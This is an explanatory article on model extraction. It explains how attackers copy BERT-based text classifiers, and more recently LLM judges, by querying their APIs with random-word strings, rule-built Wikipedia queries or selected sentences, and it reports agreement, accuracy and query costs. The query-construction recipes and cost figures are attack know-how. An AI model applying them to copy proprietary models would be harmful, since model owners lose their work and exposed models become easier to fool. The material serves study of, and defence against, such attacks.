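# Why a model trained on nonsense text can approximate another model's decision boundary

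## What does it mean to copy a model by querying it?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an interface, or API, that takes a customer's input and returns the model's prediction. The customer never sees the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that fix its behaviour) or its training data, but can save the predictions and train a second model to reproduce them. The original model is called the victim, and the second model is called the student during training and the copy afterwards.

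Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model by querying it. Some attackers want a working model without paying to develop it. Others want a substitute they can study at leisure, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original model. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat extraction as a separate class of threat to AI systems.

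*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can copy a classifier of film reviews by querying it with random sequences of words, as well as with the more natural choice of real film reviews.

### From a text to a label

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x$, here a piece of text, and computes one raw score for each of its $K$ classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and they can be any real numbers. A further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

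$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review the logits 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 9.04, gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The full vector (0.82, 0.18) is the soft label. The hard label is just the more probable class, "positive", and the classifier's confidence is the probability of that class, 0.82. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probabilities.

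The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the preferred label changes. With two classes, it lies where the logits are equal and each class has probability 0.5. Text changes in discrete steps, so few sentences will sit exactly on the boundary, but swapping a word can move a sentence across it and flip the label. Two classifiers that share a boundary and agree on the label for each side give the same hard label to every input off the boundary, even if their confidences differ.

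The softmax's outputs always sum to one, so a sentiment classifier returns a label even for a shopping list or a string of random words, often with high confidence.

### Learning from another model's answers

In ordinary supervised training, each example comes with a correct label, usually from a human annotator. Distillation puts another model's outputs in place of those labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed it as a way to squeeze a large model, the teacher, into a smaller student. The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher form the transfer set. If the teacher gives an input the probabilities $p$ and the student gives it $q$, the loss is the cross-entropy

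$$H(p, q) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log q_i$$

and training lowers its average over the transfer set. Some papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, which differs from the cross-entropy only by the entropy of $p$. The student has no influence on that quantity, so both losses reach their minimum at the same place, where $q = p$.

For the review above, the teacher returns (0.82, 0.18), and suppose the student starts at (0.60, 0.40). The cross-entropy is 0.58, the lowest value it could reach is 0.47, and the difference of 0.11 is the KL divergence. The gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit is $q_i - p_i$, so a training step pushes the "positive" logit up in proportion to 0.22 and the "negative" logit down by the same amount. This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the loss can be computed for any input the teacher answers.

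Soft labels contain information beyond the preferred class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is almost certain that two handwritten digits are both 2s. It gives the first a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and for the second digit the two chances are swapped. The student can learn from these ratios which 2s look like 3s. To make such small probabilities affect training more, Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a "temperature" above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

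They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and after they raised the constant term in its logit for "3", it got 98.6% of them right. They chose the size of that increase using test performance, which inflates the result somewhat, and every image in the transfer set was still a real digit. Even so, the student had learned a good deal about 3s from the teacher's outputs for other digits.

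### How extraction differs from distillation

Model extraction usually uses the same loss function as distillation. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on defending interfaces that return scores, describes an attacker who collects pairs of queries and returned scores, then distils a model from them. Krishna and Papernot, in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, note that extraction differs from distillation in data, access and goal.

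Someone distilling a model usually has its training set, or more data from the same source, but an attacker often does not know what the model was trained on. Extraction is data-free when the attacker has none of the model's training data and nothing similar.

A distiller can read all of the teacher's outputs and sometimes its internal activations, while an attacker sees only what the interface returns. Jagielski and colleagues order the possible outputs by how much they reveal, from the hard label alone, through the scores of the top few classes, to the full set of probabilities or the raw logits. If the attacker gets only hard labels, the loss keeps the same form, with $p$ set to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest.

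The goals also differ. Distillation serves mainly to make models smaller, while an attacker doesn't particularly need a small student and wants one that behaves like the victim. Querying can copy at most the victim's behaviour. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights coming out by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the new network from the original.

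### BERT, and the tasks it learns

In the experiments of Krishna and colleagues, all the victims and most of the students were built from one public model, BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed it at Google and described it in *BERT*. BERT converts a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors, each of which depends on all the words. Such a vector of internal activations is called a representation of the input.

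BERT's training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from unlabelled text, with 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. The network also learns to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source.

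In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer for a particular task and continues training the whole network on labelled examples. Every input to BERT begins with a special marker, and for classification the final vector at that position represents the entire text. The output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per class to produce the logits. The vector has 1,024 entries in the large version of BERT, so a two-class task adds 2,048 new weights to the roughly 340 million pretrained parameters. Devlin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (Google's machine-learning hardware).

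The attacker can build a copy the same way, by downloading BERT, attaching a new output layer, and fine-tuning on the victim's outputs. This kind of attack is data-free only with respect to the task, since both models have already been trained on a large amount of English text.

The discussion below uses four tasks. In SST-2, part of the *GLUE* (2018) collection of benchmarks, a model classifies a sentence from a movie review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the stretch of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

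SQuAD works like the others, because BERT scores each word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer and applies a softmax over the positions. Its usual measure is F1, which gives partial credit when the words of the predicted and reference answers only partly overlap.

Krishna and colleagues queried their victim models in two ways. Random-word queries are sequences of words drawn at random from a vocabulary compiled from Wikipedia. Wikipedia queries start from real sentences or paragraphs. For tasks with paired inputs, they generated the second input with a simple rule, so even Wikipedia queries are partly nonsensical on these tasks. A SQuAD question, for example, consists of words sampled from the passage, with a "what" or "where" in front and a question mark at the end.

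### Accuracy and agreement

There are two ways to grade a copy. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct label on real test data. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is how often it gives the same answer as the victim on a stated set of inputs, whether or not the answer is right.

For example, a victim model might give each of ten film reviews one of two labels and get only the last two reviews wrong. Copy A gives the same labels as the victim. Copy B gets only the first two wrong. All three models are 80% accurate, but copy A agrees with the victim on all ten reviews, while copy B agrees on six. Copy B may be just as useful as a product, but it has a different decision boundary.

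| | Wrong on reviews | Accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
| Copy A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |

Two good models will often agree merely because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that one copied the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, though neither has learned from it. The paper's remedy is to train another student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher, then compare how often each student agrees with the original teacher. If the rates are equal, the agreement comes from general competence and not from copying.

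A student model rarely agrees perfectly with its teacher, even under good conditions. Stanton and colleagues got above 99% agreement with a small network on handwritten digits, using many extra images. Agreement was far lower for a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, even though student and teacher had the same architecture.

Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the victim's exact training set, which consisted of pictures of clothing. Differences in random initialisation and in the order of the training examples were enough to limit agreement between the two models to 93.4% on test images. On images of uniformly random pixels, agreement was 60.2%. Models that largely agree on real data can therefore disagree often on noise, so an agreement figure means little unless the inputs are specified.

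### From logistic regression to text

The modern history of model extraction starts with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who copied models from the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which has one weight for each of its $d$ input features, plus a constant. Each returned probability $p$ gives a linear equation, $w \cdot x + \beta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, so $d+1$ random queries are enough to solve for the weights and the constant. The attack took 41 queries on average, and the copies matched the victim models on every input tested. Networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units took thousands of queries. To copy deep image classifiers, attackers trained a student network to imitate the victim, at first using a small set of relevant examples or a substitute dataset (*Dual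 Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, 2023). Later, data-free methods needed neither. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to generate images on which student and victim disagreed. Their student reached 0.92 times the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, after 20 million queries. By then, Krishna and colleagues had already extracted text models using random words, without searching for informative inputs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) still lists random words among the sources of queries used against language systems.

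### The puzzle

Truong and colleagues write down the attacker's aim and the attacker's training procedure as separate formulas. With $V$ for the victim and $S$ for the student, the aim is to minimise

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_V}\left[\arg\max_i V_i(x) \neq \arg\max_i S_i(x)\right]$$

which is the chance that the two hard labels differ on an input from the victim's own domain, $D_V$. The attacker has no inputs from $D_V$, so training minimises something else:

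$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\left[L(V(x), S(x))\right]$$

This is the average of a loss $L$, such as the cross-entropy, over synthetic inputs from $D_S$. The formulas don't guarantee that success on the second brings success on the first.

With random-word queries, the distance between $D_V$ and $D_S$ looks very large. $D_V$ consists of real film reviews, while $D_S$ consists of strings like one from Krishna and colleagues that begins "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", to which the victim gave a 77% probability of being negative. Such strings are out-of-distribution for the victim, meaning unlike the data it was trained on, and real reviews are out-of-distribution for the student. Stanton and colleagues call the general problem one of identifiability: many different students may fit the teacher's answers on the transfer set and still differ on the test data. A student could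 match all of the victim's answers on nonsense queries and still classify real reviews in any way at all, because the training loss doesn't measure its answers on real reviews.

When a victim labels a real review, the label is usually correct, so the student learns something true about reviews as well as something about the victim. A string of random words has no correct sentiment, so its label can only reflect how that particular network responds. Yet a student trained only on such labels can classify real reviews almost as well as the victim.

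## How good are copies trained on random word sequences?

In Krishna and colleagues' main experiment, the victim and the student both started from the 24-layer BERT-large. The attacker made as many queries as the victim had training examples: 67,349 for SST-2, 392,702 for MNLI, 87,599 for SQuAD and 9,427 for BoolQ. On the classification tasks the victim returned soft labels, but hard labels worked nearly as well.

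### Building the queries

Both query types drew on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. To make a random-word query for the sentiment victim, a program picked a length from the sentence lengths in the collection, then chose that many words uniformly at random from the 10,000 most frequent ones. "Treasury" was as likely to be chosen as "the", so the queries hardly resemble English. The victim classified one of them, "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", as positive with 99.45% confidence.

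To make a Wikipedia query, the program took a real sentence and replaced every word outside the top 10,000 with a random word from that list. One result was "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", which the victim model classified as positive with 98.59% confidence. The sentence keeps long stretches of ordinary grammar but, like the random string, is not a film review.

For MNLI, the program made the first sentence in the same way, then made the second by copying the first and replacing three words with random ones. In one pair, "fights", "State" and "known" became "released", "HMS" and "males", and the victim model classified the pair as a contradiction with 99.89% confidence.

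For SQuAD, the program made each random passage as long as a real Wikipedia paragraph and sampled its words in proportion to their frequency, so "the" and "of" appear about as often as they do in English. It then made a question from 5 to 15 words of the passage. For Wikipedia queries, it made the question the same way but used a real paragraph as the passage. For example, from a paragraph about the album *Dookie*, it made a question that begins "What are lists feature prominent", and the victim model answered "must have".

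None of this uses the victim's training data, but the pairing rules reflect some knowledge of the tasks, for instance that SQuAD questions tend to repeat words from the passage. The copies get noticeably worse without these rules.

### The main results

The table gives results on each task's development set, which consists of real, labelled examples that neither model trained on. Figures are percentages, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores.

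| Task | Victim's accuracy | Random-word copy: accuracy | Random-word copy: agreement | Wikipedia copy: accuracy | Wikipedia copy: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| MNLI | 85.8 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD | 90.6 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 76.1 | – | – | 66.8 | 72.5 |

The sentiment copy is the most impressive, getting 90.1% of real review sentences right without having seen a film review, or any sentence, during fine-tuning. That is three points below its victim, and it means over two-fifths more mistakes, since the error rate rises from 6.9% to 9.9%. On MNLI the error rate rises from 14.2% to 23.7%, so that copy is clearly worse than its victim but still much better than guessing among three labels, which would be wrong two times in three.

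Wikipedia queries gave better copies than random word sequences on every task. The gain was largest on SQuAD, where the copy recovered 95% of the victim's F1 even though every question in its training set was nonsense. On MNLI, Wikipedia queries added only 1.5 points.

The copies did worst on BoolQ. Training on random words failed to converge, and the Wikipedia copy reached 66.8% accuracy, not far above the 62.1% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer. BoolQ also had by far the fewest queries. With fifty times as many, the Wikipedia copy reached 72.7% accuracy and agreed with the victim on 84.7% of the real questions.

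The queries were cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated their cost at about $62 for SST-2, $115 for SQuAD and $388 for MNLI, based on Google Cloud's advertised prices. Only the SST-2 estimate uses the price of the actual service. Google didn't sell the other two services, so Krishna and colleagues used the prices of similar ones.

### More queries

Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth to ten times the size of the original dataset. They also trained models on fractions of the original data, which shows how useful a real example is compared with a nonsense one.

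| Task | Training data | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Original | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | – | – | – |
| | Random-word | 75.9 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| | Wikipedia | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | Original | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | – | – | – |
| | Random-word | 59.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
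| | Wikipedia | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD | Original | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| | Random-word | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| | Wikipedia | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |

On SST-2, the random-word copy makes most of its progress between about 6,700 and 13,500 queries, then levels off near 90%. The SQuAD copy gains 25 points and is still improving slowly at 876,000 queries. The MNLI copy stalls at least seven points below its victim, and doubling the queries from five to ten times the original size doesn't help. A shortage of random strings therefore doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap on SST-2 and MNLI.

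Real examples train a copy far more efficiently than random ones. About 6,700 real SST-2 sentences with their original labels gave 90.4%, and matching that took about 135,000 random strings. On SQuAD, a tenth of the original data gave 84.1 F1, and the random-word copy passed that only with fifty times as many examples, or five times the size of the original dataset. On MNLI, a tenth of the real pairs gave 81.9%, which no number of random pairs that Krishna and colleagues tried could match. The attack still works because random strings cost nothing to make and very little to have labelled.

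SST-2 may also be an unusually easy target. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, 2023) could copy an SST-2 classifier with as little as 5% of its training data, while MNLI took much more. They suspect that SST-2 is close to linear, meaning that a weighted sum of simple features, such as which words occur, gets most answers right. If so, the best-known number in this literature comes from the task on which word order matters least, and the 76.3% on MNLI is probably a better guide to how well random words work on harder tasks.

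### How closely does the copy match its victim?

On SST-2, the random-word copy agreed with its victim on 92.8% of real sentences. Since there are only two labels, the published figures are enough to work out how the two models' mistakes overlap. The victim was wrong on 6.9% of sentences, the copy was wrong on 9.9%, and they disagreed on 7.2%. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If $a$ is the share of sentences on which only the copy is wrong and $b$ the share on which only the victim is wrong, then

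$$a + b = 7.2, \qquad a - b = 9.9 - 6.9 = 3.0$$

which gives $a = 5.1$ and $b = 2.1$. That leaves 4.8% of sentences on which both are wrong, so the copy repeats about 70% of the victim's mistakes. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, it would repeat about 10%.

The copy may not have learned those mistakes from the nonsense text, since two models trained separately on real reviews would also share many of them. Krishna and colleagues report no control for this on SST-2, such as the unrelated teacher that Stanton and colleagues later proposed.

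Krishna and colleagues ran something close to a control on SQuAD. They trained five victims on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and measured how closely the victims' answers matched. The next table compares those figures with the agreement between victim and copy. All figures are F1 scores, and the copies had not trained on the nonsense queries in the table.

| Inputs | Two victims with different seeds | Victim and random-word copy | Victim and Wikipedia copy |
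|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| New Wikipedia queries | 53.0 | – | 59.2 |
| New random-word queries | 41.2 | 50.5 | – |

The random-word copy matched its victim better on real questions, which it had not trained on, than on new random-word queries (78.1 F1 versus 50.5). The Wikipedia copy shows the same pattern, with 86.6 versus 59.2. This is unusual, because a model normally does best on new inputs of the kind it trained on.

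The first column partly explains this. Two victims with the same training data give nearly the same answers to real questions but very different answers to nonsense. Nonsense questions have no right answer for the models to learn, so a copy can match the victim on them only by reproducing details of its weights that changing the seed would alter.

The copy reproduces some of its victim's peculiarities. On random-word queries it matches its victim better than another victim does, by 9.3 points, and the Wikipedia copy leads by 6.2 points on Wikipedia queries. On real questions, however, a fresh model trained on SQuAD is closer to the victim than either copy is. Agreement of 78.1 or 86.6 on real questions therefore shows that the copy has become good at the task, but is weak evidence that it has learned anything peculiar to its victim.

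Krishna and colleagues conclude that their copies have poor functional equivalence with the victim models. Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. The copy approximates the victim's decision boundary where real data lie, but the two boundaries can be quite different elsewhere.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use model explanations, recommends measuring agreement on both test data and inputs sampled uniformly from the whole input space before claiming to have recovered a model's function. For text, a uniform sample would be almost all gibberish, so the 50.5 F1 on random-word queries is roughly the uniform-sample measurement the survey recommends.

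An attacker who only wants a working sentiment classifier loses three points. The copy is less useful for finding inputs that fool the original, because such inputs are often strange, and the copy predicts the original's output poorly on strange inputs.

### Choosing better queries

Random words are about the least selective queries possible, and Krishna and Papernot describe their results as a lower bound on what a more careful attacker could do. The earlier paper *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) selected queries with active learning, which uses the student's current state to choose each new batch, for instance the sentences it is least certain about. With 10,000 to 30,000 public sentences as queries, choosing them purely at random was never the best strategy on any of the paper's text datasets. The victim models were small convolutional networks without BERT's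 pretraining. For ActiveThief, a closely related method, the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists agreement of 76–78% after 10,000 queries and 86–90% after 89,000.

Krishna and colleagues tried an active-learning approach, using an algorithm that changes a text piece by piece to alter a classifier's output, with little success. This kind of search is awkward with text because an attacker can't adjust a word slightly to move towards the decision boundary, as they could with a pixel.

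Later work mostly searched for relevant sentences instead. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has only a few hundred queries and receives only hard labels. The method starts with all the sentences in WikiText-103. A publicly available model trained on MNLI scores whether each sentence implies a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review", and the attacker keeps those that score at least 0.95. This step requires only public knowledge of what the victim is for. To keep the queries from repeating one another, a clustering algorithm then sorts the remaining sentences into as many groups as the attacker has queries, and the attacker sends the sentence nearest the centre of each group.

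The table gives average agreement over ten runs, with BERT-base as both victim and student. "Least certain" is the active-learning strategy described above.

| Victim's task | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Least certain sentences | Filtered and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Sentiment (IMDB reviews) | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
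| News topics (AG News) | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

Wikipedia contains little that resembles hate speech, so the hate-speech victim model's answers to random sentences can be as lopsided as thirty to one. With 191 queries, the copy trained on random sentences agreed with the victim 45.2% of the time in all ten runs, as expected if it had learned to give the same label every time. Selection made the least difference on news topics, and Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia articles already read like news.

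Dai and colleagues also tried random words, and report in a footnote that these did not work well. This fits the earlier results, because random words can produce a good copy, but only with many queries. With 6,700 queries, Krishna and colleagues' random-word copy of the SST-2 victim was only 75.9% accurate, against 89.6% for the Wikipedia copy, and Dai and colleagues had only a small fraction of that number.

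An attacker needs fewer queries when they are closer to the victim's own data. When Dai and colleagues used 800 queries on the IMDB victim, random Wikipedia sentences gave 66.8% agreement, SST-2's film-review sentences gave 77.4%, and the victim's own training reviews gave 85.6%. Shafran and colleagues found the same on MNLI, with a BERT-base victim that was 83.64% accurate. A copy trained on a tenth of the real training pairs and nothing else was 77.85% accurate, and one trained on half of them was 81.94% accurate. Adding nonsense or Wikipedia queries helped attackers with few real examples but did little for those with many.

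Shafran and colleagues also compared two kinds of nonsense text: real words sampled at random, much as Krishna and colleagues had done, and strings sampled letter by letter, which contained no real words. The letter strings were far less useful. Their explanation is that random-word strings share many common words with real MNLI sentences. If so, "random" is a slightly misleading name for them, because many of the words, though randomly ordered, also appeared in the victim's training data.

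An attacker today has less need for either kind of nonsense, since a language model can write plausible inputs. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, had GPT-4 write examples for each of the victim's classes and kept only those that the victim put in the intended class. They then added noisy variants to explore the area around the decision boundary, and removed outliers. For an IMDB victim with 86.7% accuracy, the copy reached 80.6% accuracy and 86.7% agreement with the victim. An attacker with the victim's full training set and architecture reached 85.5% accuracy and 88.6% agreement. On BBC news topics, the victim's accuracy was 95.5% and the copy's was 87.2%. The attack counts as data-free, although GPT-4's training data presumably included many film reviews.

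The models being copied have also changed. *HateBench* (2025) copied three hate-speech detectors, including the moderation service Perspective, using text from outside the detectors' training distribution. Students built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, agreed with the detectors 94–96% of the time. Dai and colleagues copied several models, including ChatGPT prompted to act as a hate-speech detector. Their best student, trained on about 1,500 filtered queries, agreed with ChatGPT 85.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the same student trained on random sentences.

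In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied language models that grade other models' answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method picks queries that differ in meaning, that the current student's predictions are uncertain on, and that are likely to reveal the judge's biases. The copies reached accuracies of up to 73.3% when scoring single answers and 87.0% when choosing between two. The largest victim with public weights has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly five thousand times as many as BERT-large. Krishna and colleagues' figures come from an older generation of fine-tuned classifiers and may not hold for victims of this size. Sun and colleagues also want their queries to pass for normal use, which rules out random words.

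## Why does a text classifier answer gibberish with confidence?

The softmax makes a sentiment classifier give gibberish some label, but not a confident one, because equal logits would give each of the two labels 50%. The victim model in Krishna and colleagues' study called one random string positive with 99.45% confidence, which means its two logits were about 5.2 apart ($\log(0.9945/0.0055) \approx 5.2$). It labeled another random string with 76.5% confidence, which needs a gap of only 1.2. High confidence on gibberish therefore means that something in the string or the network pushes the logits well apart.

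### What training leaves open

With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. For two classes with a logit gap of $g$ in favour of the correct one, this equals $\log(1 + e^{-g})$. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap on examples the model already classifies correctly. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives overfitting to this loss as one explanation of overconfidence.

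Text classifiers can be overconfident even on ordinary text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on MNLI. Their classifier labelled 87.3% of real sentence pairs correctly, but its average confidence was 98.3%.

Standard sentiment and inference datasets contain no gibberish, so it doesn't affect the training loss. Suppose two sentiment classifiers give identical probabilities on every training review, but on random strings one has a confidence of 50% and the other 99%. Their training loss is the same, so ordinary training doesn't favour the less confident one. Feng and colleagues argue that their models stayed confident on nonsense because nobody had trained them to be less confident. Developers can add nonsense to the training data with its own label.

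A classifier's response to gibberish is a side effect of the function it learned for real text. In many networks, that function gives large gaps between class scores far from the training data, and therefore high confidence. It could in principle have flattened out there instead, giving small gaps and confidences near 50%.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier built from ReLU units can be highly confident about inputs very unlike those it was trained on. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers fully connected networks and the convolutional and residual networks common in image classification.

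For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so the whole network reduces to $f(x) = Vx + b$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits. The pattern changes only at flat boundaries, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $b$. Such a function is called piecewise affine.

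Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $a$. The point $ax$ moves outward along a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries, and then stays in one region for good. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$f_i(ax) - f_j(ax) = a\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the row of $V$ for class $i$. The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to $a$, so one class pulls further and further ahead, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, and it leaves out a negligible set of directions in which the leading classes tie. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network.

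With two classes and a gap of $0.5a$ between their logits, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5a})$. It rises from 0.62 at $a = 1$ to 0.92 at $a = 5$ and 0.99 at $a = 10$, even though the input is moving further from the training data. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 would lower the confidence at $a = 10$ to 0.62, but it would reach 0.99 again at $a = 100$, and any other fixed temperature would also only shift the rise to a different range of $a$.

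Some classifiers do have low confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of one term per training example, and each term shrinks rapidly as the distance between the input and that example grows. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are almost equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also proved this, which shows that overconfidence far from the data comes from the type of network and not from classification itself.

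The theorem doesn't apply directly to BERT because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that even images fall outside it, because pixel values have a maximum. Text is more restricted still, because each token selects one vector from a fixed table. An attacker can submit the word "film" but can't multiply its vector by ten. BERT would cancel the factor of ten anyway, because it normalises its vectors at the start and again in every layer, subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The logits can't grow without limit either, since the vector that reaches the output layer has a limited size.

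Only the weaker point that an input can produce a large logit gap without resembling any training example carries over to BERT. The input's representation just has to lie far enough along the direction that separates one class from another. For text, the remaining question is what in a meaningless string could put its representation there.

### Deleting words until the meaning is gone

Feng and colleagues approached this by removing words from real inputs. They measured a word's importance as the fall in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

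$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the label the model originally predicted and $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$. The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates importance, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. It also explores several deletions at each step to find the shortest possible inputs.

The experiments tested networks from before BERT on SQuAD, on questions about pictures, and on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task as MNLI. They shortened only the question, or in SNLI only the second sentence. SQuAD questions and picture questions each shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and SNLI sentences to 1.5. The networks' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the picture questions.

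In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla spends money from an investor, Astor, on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another passage names the places where two football teams trained. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the program deleted "Broncos" first, because it ranked that word as the least important. A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence in the start of its answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Confidence was 0.93 for "Where did practice Super?" and fell to 0.40 only after the program deleted "Where". The model seems to have relied on a question word and a rough topic, and made little use of the rest.

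People did much worse on the shortened inputs. Crowd workers' F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on SNLI pairs with the label "entailment" fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. When Feng and colleagues showed workers a shortened SQuAD question beside one with words deleted at random, the workers preferred the first only 54% of the time.

The procedure shows that a few deletions can turn many real inputs into nonsense that the model still answers confidently. It can't show how often nonsense in general gets a confident answer, because it searches for inputs that keep the model's answer.

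### Scrambling real sentences

Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens without searching for inputs that cause it. They altered real inputs in nine ways that should destroy the meaning. Three only reorder the words, by sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, or shuffling them until no two neighbours remain together. A fourth replaces one text of a pair with a sorted copy of the other. Four more use importance scores like those of Feng and colleagues, for instance to delete the less important half of the tokens or replace it with random ones. The ninth runs the input through a crude machine-translation system trained on examples of a single label.

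A model that detected the damage would have low confidence, and its label would match the original one only by chance. The table shows RoBERTa's results as percentages. QQP and MRPC involve classifying whether two texts mean the same thing. Chance is 33% for MNLI and SNLI and 50% for the other tasks.

| Task | Confidence on real text | Confidence on altered text | Same label after shuffling | Same label after replacing half the tokens |
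|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 98.3 | 94.6 | 79.4 | 63.0 |
| SNLI | 98.4 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 51.9 |
| QQP | 98.9 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 69.9 |
| MRPC | 98.4 | 97.8 | 80.4 | 56.6 |
| SST-2 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 84.8 | 78.1 |

The model's confidence hardly changed, even when its label did. After random tokens replaced half of each SNLI sentence, the model gave its original label only about half the time, but its average confidence was still 93.4%.

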